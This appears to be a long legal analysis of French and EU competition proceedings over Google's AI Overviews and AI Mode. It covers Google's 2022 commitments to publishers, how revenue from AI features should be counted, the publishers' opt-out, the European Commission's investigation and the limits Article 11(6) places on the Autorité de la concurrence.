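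Publishers with access to the setting have a harder case to make. They can point to the visibility they lose by withdrawing, but Google can reply that a site naturally does not appear in a feature it refuses.

In 2024 the Autorité de la concurrence said it would watch the "possible consequences" of AI opt-outs as well as whether they worked. That gives publishers some room to argue about those consequences, but none of the commitments promises that they can refuse a feature without being disadvantaged. A new abuse-of-dominance case would be a better way to address the pressure on publishers to accept a feature because their competitors do, since the Autorité could then examine the market as a whole.

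Some publishers also object to the new page itself. A source close to them told mind Media that Google had pushed their content into the background without discussion or agreement, in "manifest" breach of its commitments. SEPM's president, Fabrice Claverie, said the commitments bar Google from degrading how it displays publishers' content.

Two of Google's commitments are relevant to AI summaries, and they protect different publishers. The fifth covers only harm connected with Google's negotiations with publishers. Google has a good argument that AI summaries fall outside it, because they push down links to every site.

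The third commitment requires Google to keep displaying a publisher's content in the same way while talks last. The Autorité's summary of it contains no exception for new features, which helps publishers that were in talks on 22 July. But the obligation refers to the settings the publisher has chosen, which suggests it covers the length of extracts and the size of images more than their position on the page. Google can argue that it complies because each extract looks the same as before and is only further down, and that is probably the better reading of the commitment.

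Google's claim that opting out does not affect ranking is easier to test. In 2023, Google gave the monitoring trustee figures on each publisher's impressions, clicks, click rate and average position before and after negotiations began, and the trustee accepted them as a check on the fifth commitment. The same comparison could show what happens when a site opts out of AI summaries. It would have to include similar sites that stayed in, because the launch changed everyone's results pages at once. If the Autorité applied the rule it used in 2024, it would count a failure to provide this evidence against Google.

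### Direct or indirect revenue

In 2024, the Autorité criticised Google for leaving out Google Maps, Google Finance and Google Trends when counting revenue, although all three displayed protected content. In the corrective measures attached to that decision, Google promised to count such a service under direct revenue if it carried advertising, and otherwise to count any benefit under indirect revenue.

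By that rule, advertising on a results page where a summary shows protected content belongs in the direct base. AI Mode would also belong there if it carried advertising in France, and otherwise in the indirect base.

The label affects the amount because Google also promised that the total for indirect revenue would be at least as high as the total for direct search revenue. Under the invented figures used earlier for the 2023 settlement, Google would owe the whole press €9 million. Suppose it then attributes another €10 million to press content in AI summaries.

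| Invented figures | AI revenue counted as direct | AI revenue treated as already covered by the indirect sum |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search revenue | €90 million | €80 million |
| Discover and News | €20 million | €20 million |
| Indirect revenue | €90 million | €80 million |
| Payment at 5% | €10 million | €9 million |

Counting the money from AI summaries as direct raises both totals, so Google has a reason to call the benefit indirect and to say that its existing sum already covers it. Publishers should resist that argument for AI Overviews, where the advertising and the summary are on the same page.

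Google's best argument is that AI summaries may bring in no extra money. In Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment, hiding the summaries did not change clicks on Google's advertisements. But Article L.218-4 bases payment on income from using press content, not on the increase caused by a new feature. A summary that answers a question on Google's own page also fits the Paris Court of Appeal's reasoning about how press content attracts users.

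If advertising revenue stays the same, publishers have to argue for a larger share of it. They can say that a summary written mainly from newspaper articles contributes more to a page than one link among ten. Google treats all unpaid results equally, which would not reflect that difference. But the Autorité said in 2024 that it would require an objective justification for any fall in what Google pays for displaying press content in Search. Google would have to give one if counting the links in summaries diluted the newspapers' share.

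The publishers' case is strongest on data. The Autorité de la concurrence held in 2024 that the figures Google gives a publisher must be closely linked to Google's offer. The current list of data has no item for AI Overviews or AI Mode. The figure for general search results may include links in AI Overviews, but a publisher cannot separate them. AI Mode is not one of the four search tabs on which Google reports.

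An offer based partly on figures the publisher cannot see repeats one of the 2024 breaches. Google can point out that it follows the agreed list and already reports in Search Console how often its AI features display a site. But those reports contain no revenue figures, and Article L.218-4 requires all the information needed for a transparent assessment of the payment.

The second commitment lets publishers ask for more information during their talks, so they do not have to wait for the next yearly review of the list. A useful request would cover how many AI answers Google fetched the publisher's articles for, how many linked to them, how many clicks resulted and the advertising revenue from those pages.

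The six-search limit on the indirect revenue Google reports also needs a new definition. In AI Mode, a reader might ask seven follow-up questions about an election and then look for a hotel. The hotel advertisement falls outside the limit if each question counts as a search, but within it if the whole conversation counts as one.

### Before launch or on request

The commitments offer little support for the Alliance's demand for approval before launch. They provide for talks on request, during which Google keeps displaying the publisher's content, so they allow payment to come after use.

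Article L.218-2 of the intellectual property code requires prior permission, which is hard to reconcile with including every site by default if an AI answer uses protected content. Advocate General Szpunar has rejected the idea that publishers consent by leaving their pages open. PPC Land says the summaries appeared without a licence that covered them. Google's offer to update its licences could suggest that it also doubted they covered the summaries, although it may only have wanted to change the payment. A publisher could use this argument in an infringement claim, but it does not by itself prove that Google breached its commitments.

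To bring the launch within the commitments, publishers would have to rely on the commitments' purpose and compare the launch with the terms Google imposed in 2019. The comparison has some force, but this time Google offered to pay and gave at least some sites a separate way to refuse. The Autorité would have to read the commitments very broadly to find in them a ban on launching before agreement.

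A claim about the negotiations is more promising. Claverie told mind Media that there had been no discussion or negotiation, only incomplete information about the launch. If publishers asked to negotiate the new use and Google would discuss only its own update to their licences, that would resemble its conduct in 2020, when it kept returning to Showcase. In July 2026, the Autorité also objected to Meta's insistence on its own calculation method.

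When the Alliance complained on 11 August, twenty days after the launch, Google could not yet have missed the deadline for making an offer. Even if a publisher had completed a request on launch day, Google would have had until 22 October. As of early December, a publisher that asked in July and still has no proper offer can allege a breach of the fourth commitment without having to argue that Google needed approval before launch.

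### The Autorité's options

The Autorité can combine several of the following measures, but each has its own requirements.

| Measure | What the Autorité would have to establish | What publishers could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | A breach of at least one commitment; its seriousness and effects determine the amount | Pressure on Google to comply, but no money for themselves |
| Order with a daily penalty | A specific obligation that Google has failed to perform | An offer or data by a fixed date |
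| Interim measures | A probable abuse that directly causes serious and immediate harm | Talks, data and protection of their display while the main case continues |
| Revised commitments | A material change in the facts, or incomplete, inaccurate or misleading information behind the 2022 decision | Express rules on AI summaries |
| Renewal in 2027 | Reasons for keeping the commitments, without any need to prove a breach | Up to five more years of data, supervision and arbitration |

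The Autorité would need the least new reasoning to fine Google if it concentrated on missing data and unequal access to the opt-out. It regards any breach of commitments as serious because the company itself proposed them.

If Google contests the breaches this time, the case will probably last longer than the previous one, and an appeal could produce the first court ruling on the reasoning used against Bard. Publishers might gain a more authoritative precedent or lose the one they now rely on.

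A daily penalty suits obligations with a clear deadline, such as supplying a missing set of figures on AI summaries. It would work less well for the obligation to negotiate in good faith, since the two sides could argue every day about whether Google was negotiating properly. At the 2021 rate, a month's delay in one negotiation would cost Google about €9 million. The Autorité imposed the 2021 penalty together with a finding that Google had disobeyed earlier orders, and would probably need a similar finding to impose one now.

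Publishers would need to file a new main complaint to seek interim measures, because the Autorité closed the 2019 case when it accepted Google's commitments. They would also have to prove an emergency even though Google is still paying them, a difficulty they did not have with Meta.

A new abuse case might also overlap with European Commission proceedings. The Commission opened an investigation into both features in December 2025, according to mind Media. Burnod (2026) reports in *Google AI Overview* that a coalition of French publishers has since complained to the Commission as well.

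The Autorité could revise the commitments on two grounds, the more straightforward being a material change in the facts. In 2022 the parties were negotiating over a results page of links, extracts and photographs, and Google has now put its own written answer above them. Google could reply that the commitments already include a clause covering new services, but that clause contains no rule for how to count an AI answer or how a publisher can refuse one.

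The other ground is that the Autorité had incomplete information, because Google did not disclose during the talks on the commitments that it was already collecting press content for PaLM 2. Google would argue that the commitments were about displaying content, so the omission did not affect the decision. That defence is reasonable on payment for extracts but less convincing on transparency and opt-outs, which the Autorité might have wanted to settle in 2022 if it had known.

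The decision accepting the final text of Google's commitments came just over six months after its first offer. A revision that took as long and started in January 2027 would end shortly before the first term expires on 27 July.

None of these measures would compensate publishers for readers lost since the launch. Publishers would have to go to court for that, as some have over other Google practices. Himoff notes that on 29 June 2026 a Paris court ordered Google to pay €126 million to Prisma Media, *Le Figaro*, Les Echos-Le Parisien and Dailymotion over its conduct in online advertising.

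Renewing the commitments unchanged in 2027 would leave publishers with no specific data on AI summaries and no right to refuse them page by page. Publishers would gain more if the Autorité revised the commitments at the same time.

The Court of Justice may have ruled on Google's chatbot by then. If it decides that most AI answers fall outside the neighbouring right, Google will have a strong argument against new rules on payment. The Autorité could still ask for better information and a workable opt-out, as it did over Bard.

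## December 2025 to late 2026: the European Commission's investigation and the French complaint in Brussels

On 9 December 2025, seven months before AI Overviews and AI Mode reached France, the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google's use of other companies' content for AI. The Commission enforces competition law across the EU, and a decision against Google could give publishers rights that the French commitments do not. Meanwhile, the investigation limits what the Autorité can do.

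### What the Commission is examining

*Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, the European Commission's announcement of the case, describes concerns about web publishers and YouTube. Google may have used publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse and still keep access to its search engine. People who upload videos to YouTube must let Google train AI models on their videos without payment, and YouTube's rules bar rival AI developers from training on those videos.

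The Commission suspects Google of two kinds of abuse. The first is unfair trading terms, which the Autorité also suspected in 2020. According to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said Google may be using its dominance to "impose unfair trading conditions on publishers". The second is privileged access to content, which would harm rival AI companies. A newspaper can block a rival's crawler and ask for a licence fee, but blocking Google's is hardly a realistic option. Publishers would gain indirectly if the Commission ended that advantage, because Google would have to bargain for news as its rivals do.

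Publishers had asked for the investigation. In July 2025 RTÉ reported a complaint from the legal campaign group Foxglove and its partners, who wanted independent news sites to be able to opt out of Google's AI summaries. Google replied that claims about lost search traffic are often based on incomplete and skewed data.

The European Publishers Council (2026) filed a further complaint on 10 February 2026. The council alleges that Google makes publishers supply content free for AI as a condition of staying visible in search, and argues that applying the same terms to everyone does not make them fair. It also argues that Google's refusal to license news holds back the market in which other AI companies pay for it. According to evidence cited in the complaint, fewer than 5% of queries in conversational interfaces like AI Mode lead to a click on a website. Business Recorder's *Google hit by European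 publishers’ complaint to EU over AI Overviews* reports that Google called the publishers' claims inaccurate.

The Council also alleges breaches of the press publishers' neighbouring right and treats them as a sign of abuse. If the Court of Justice decides in *Like Company* that most AI answers fall outside that right, the Council will have to rely on Google's bargaining power alone. That may be enough, since a dominant company can impose unfair terms without infringing copyright.

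### How the case could end

The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing the investigation, and opening a case does not commit it to finding an abuse. According to its list of antitrust news, it recently closed an investigation into the heart-device maker Edwards Lifesciences after the company withdrew the policy at issue. In another recent case, it invited comments on promises by the drug company Sanofi, then made them legally binding. If the Commission finds an abuse by Google, it can order the company to stop and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

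The Commission can also act before it reaches a final decision. In early December 2025, a few days before it opened the Google case, it began investigating Meta for shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. Within a year it had sent Meta formal objections and ordered it to restore the rivals' free access until the investigation ends. Meta had announced changes to its policy in March 2026, but the Commission went ahead, so a voluntary change by Google may not end its case.

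Publishers would find a similar order harder to obtain. The Commission ordered Meta to act because it saw a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. In France, serious and immediate harm to a sector or to the complaining company is enough, so lost payments can justify an urgent order, as they did against Meta in July 2026. In Brussels, publishers would have to show that the summaries were damaging competition itself in a way that a later decision could not repair. The European Publishers Council seems to have had this test in mind when it called the harm "structural and irreversible". It argued that a publisher cut off from its readers loses subscribers and data that compensation cannot restore.

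### Google's opt-out

In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out from AI search features, which Google had announced on 3 June. The Commission asked whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. Replies were due by 28 August and could determine the outcome of the case, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

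Reuters calls the opt-out a proposal, although Google had already begun to introduce it. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google plans to offer it worldwide. But the British order behind it does not apply in the EU, and the Commission has not made the opt-out binding there. The Commission invited public comments on a formal offer from Sanofi, but it has not done so with Google. Unless the Autorité finds that the French commitments require the opt-out, Google could change or withdraw it in France without breaking a specific promise to a regulator.

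The opt-out addresses part of the Commission's concern as worded in December 2025, because a publisher can now refuse AI use without losing access to Google Search. It does not cover payment or the visibility that publishers may lose by opting out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, describes both of their options as unattractive.

The British regulator is more optimistic. It suggested that publishers would be in a stronger position to negotiate content deals, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026). That is plausible if many publishers opt out together, or if one has reporting that Google cannot find elsewhere. But a regional daily that opts out of summaries on national politics has little leverage, because Google can use its competitors' articles instead. It is therefore sensible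 for the Commission to ask whether publishers will use the opt-out.

The answers may be hard to interpret, however. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that publishers with new Google deals cannot opt out of AI indexing. If those publishers stay in the summaries, their presence reflects what Google was willing to pay for and doesn't show whether the opt-out works.

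The replies to the questionnaire are not public, but some publishers have stated their views elsewhere. At the French launch, CPA, GESTE and SPIIL said the opt-out only partly met their concerns and that Google still had to address the rest. They had no separate figures yet for clicks from the AI features, so they could not work out how much they would lose by staying in or opting out. Noella Boullay, the CPA's deputy director, went further, saying her organisation did not want the features in France while Google used publishers' content without getting their consent or giving them a share of the value.

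The Commission also asked about the search box changes Google announced in May 2026, which combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into one AI search. The more of the results page AI search takes up, the more visibility a publisher loses by refusing it. Combining the two could also matter to the Autorité, because it becomes harder to treat AI Overviews as part of Search and AI Mode as a new service under the 2022 commitments.

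By 2 December 2026 the Commission's antitrust news list showed no formal objections, binding commitments or interim measures in the Google AI case.

### The French complaint of October 2026

In July, the CPA, GESTE and SPIIL said they would measure the effects of the launch, document the economic damage and prepare a collective response. Fourteen weeks later, they complained to the Commission together with the magazine publishers' union SEPM and the specialist press federation FNPS. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reports that their joint statement is dated 29 October and that GESTE posted it online the next day.

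The five bodies argue that publishers depend on Google's search engine to reach readers, while Google uses their content for features likely to replace visits to their sites. They say publishers have neither transparency about this use nor "effective control" over it. According to *AI Overviews et AI Mode* (Belly, 2026), they also accuse Google of unfair terms and of favouring its own services, and report losses of traffic and subscriptions since July.

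The accusation that Google favours its own services has a precedent. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's finding that Google had abused its dominance by giving its shopping comparison service better placement than rival services. The precedent fits only partly, because Google Shopping was separate from general search, while Google can describe an AI summary as an improvement to the search engine itself. Publishers would have to show that the summary competes with their articles, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives them some evidence of this.

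The public statement gives too little detail to judge how strong the French evidence is. The five bodies did not publish the complaint, and Rijo found no traffic figures, list of affected sites, case number or reference to a particular treaty article in their statement. They say the file contains facts collected from French publishers and an analysis of Google's practices since the launch. It may be most useful to the Commission because of when the launch happened. France got the summaries later than every other EU country, so publishers could record their traffic before and after a known date. The early French figures are mixed, though, and a decline that began in April would be hard to attribute to a launch in July.

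The coalition includes more than newspapers. The SEPM represents 80 publishing companies, and the SPIIL represents 250, which produce 350 publications. GESTE represents about a hundred online publishers, including music platforms and mobile services, and the CPA represents digital marketing companies. Many of these businesses publish no news and have no neighbouring right to enforce, but they can lose visits to AI summaries just as newspapers can.

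The Alliance did not sign, and there appears to be no public explanation. Its own complaint to the Autorité was still pending. The two camps also overlap. GESTE's president, Bertrand Gié, is an executive at the Figaro group, and the Alliance's president, Marc Feuillée, runs the group's newspaper.

### Article 11(6) and the Autorité's powers

Regulation 1/2003 divides the enforcement of EU competition law between the Commission and national authorities. Under Article 11(6), once the Commission opens proceedings, national authorities can no longer apply EU competition rules to the practices concerned. This prevents two regulators from deciding the same case differently. The Commission opened proceedings in the Google case and notified the national authorities, so the Autorité can no longer bring its own Article 102 case over the same conduct.

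The Autorité could not avoid this by relying on the French ban on abuse of dominance alone. Under Article 3 of the regulation, a national authority that applies its own law to an abuse covered by Article 102 must also apply Article 102. In *Toshiba* (2012), the Court of Justice held that an authority that has lost the power to apply the EU rules also loses the power to apply its national equivalent to the same conduct. The power returns when the Commission's proceedings end.

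In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the Court held that Article 11(6) blocks only proceedings over the same alleged infringements by the same companies, on the same product and geographic markets, during the same period. The Autorité could argue that the French launch concerns a different market and a later period, because neither AI feature was available in France in December 2025 and the Commission has treated general search markets as national in earlier Google cases.

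That argument is ingenious but probably too narrow. The Commission is investigating a continuing practice, and its announcement does not limit the case to particular countries or exclude France. The Commission can exclude a country explicitly, as it did in 2020 when it opened a case against Amazon covering the whole European Economic Area except Italy, where the national authority was already investigating.

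A claim for abuse of economic dependence, a separate offence in French law, might have a better chance. The press groups also alleged this in 2019, but the Autorité did not rule on it. Regulation 1/2003 lets member states keep stricter rules on a single company's conduct, and its recitals give rules against abusing economically dependent businesses as an example. Google would reply that the claim concerned the same conduct under another name.

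Enforcing the 2022 commitments is different because the Autorité has to prove only that Google breached them, not that it abused a dominant position. If Google withheld figures that a publisher needed to assess an offer, that would be a breach whether or not AI Overviews distorts competition. On that reasoning, Article 11(6) should not prevent the Autorité from imposing a fine.

Google could object that the Autorité accepted the commitments while applying Article 102, and that enforcing them against AI summaries amounts to applying Article 102 again. This objection is weak for duties that the commitments set out clearly, such as supplying data or making an offer within three months. It becomes stronger the more broadly the Autorité interprets the commitments. If the Autorité fined Google because publishers felt forced to accept AI summaries, it would be ruling on almost exactly what the Commission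 is investigating. No EU judgment appears to settle when enforcing commitments counts as applying Article 102 again.

Revising the commitments carries a similar risk. Under the regulation, accepting commitments is one of the decisions a national authority can take when applying Article 102, so adding rules on AI summaries to them could count as deciding the Commission's case. Renewing the existing commitments unchanged in 2027 would be safer.

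A legal challenge could also slow the French route. Article 16(1) of the regulation requires national courts to avoid judgments that would conflict with a decision the Commission is considering. If Google appealed against a new fine, the Paris Court of Appeal might have to decide whether to wait for the Commission's decision. It would have little reason to wait if the dispute were about missing data, but more if it were about whether Google's terms for AI use were fair.

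The Alliance based its August request on the commitments, which is the approach least exposed to Article 11(6). Its public statement, as published by CEPIC, does not mention the Commission's case, so there is no evidence that the regulation influenced that choice. Article 11(6) does not affect copyright law, so a publisher can still ask a French court to enforce its neighbouring right, as AFP did against X.

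### What each route can deliver

| | Commission investigation | Enforcing the 2022 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Control over use | Could make an opt-out binding and set rules for how it works | No express right to refuse AI features, though the Bard decision helps sites that had no separate opt-out |
| Payment | Could require fairer terms, but is unlikely to set a price | Google must make an offer within three months, and arbitrators can set the amount |
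| Speed | No deadline | Eight months in 2023–24, with a settlement |
| Territory | The EU and the wider European Economic Area | France |
| Who can benefit | Web publishers of all kinds | Publishers and agencies with a neighbouring right |

The Commission is better placed to improve the opt-out because publishers have the same difficulty in every country where Google shows AI summaries, and Google runs much the same search engine in all of them. A binding decision could require Google to offer controls for individual pages or provide separate click figures, or it could ban contracts that make publishers give up their right to refuse. The European Publishers Council has asked for enforceable control, data on the effects of AI features, and a framework for licensing and payment.

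The French commitments on payment already provide what the Council is asking for in general terms. A publisher does not have to wait for the Commission to decide what fair terms would look like, but it would still have to argue over whether AI answers use protected content, and the commitments do not guarantee a good price.

The European Commission could take years to reach a decision on AI summaries. It opened its investigation into Google's advertising technology on 22 June 2021 and fined the company €2.95 billion in September 2025, more than four years later. At the same pace, a decision on AI summaries would come in early 2030. The Commission could move faster by accepting commitments, and its order against Meta shows that it can intervene within a year when it considers a case urgent.

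The French commitments expire on 27 July 2027. If the Autorité let them lapse while the Commission's case was still open, Article 11(6) could stop it from bringing a new abuse case over AI summaries to replace them. French publishers would then have to enforce their neighbouring right in the courts.
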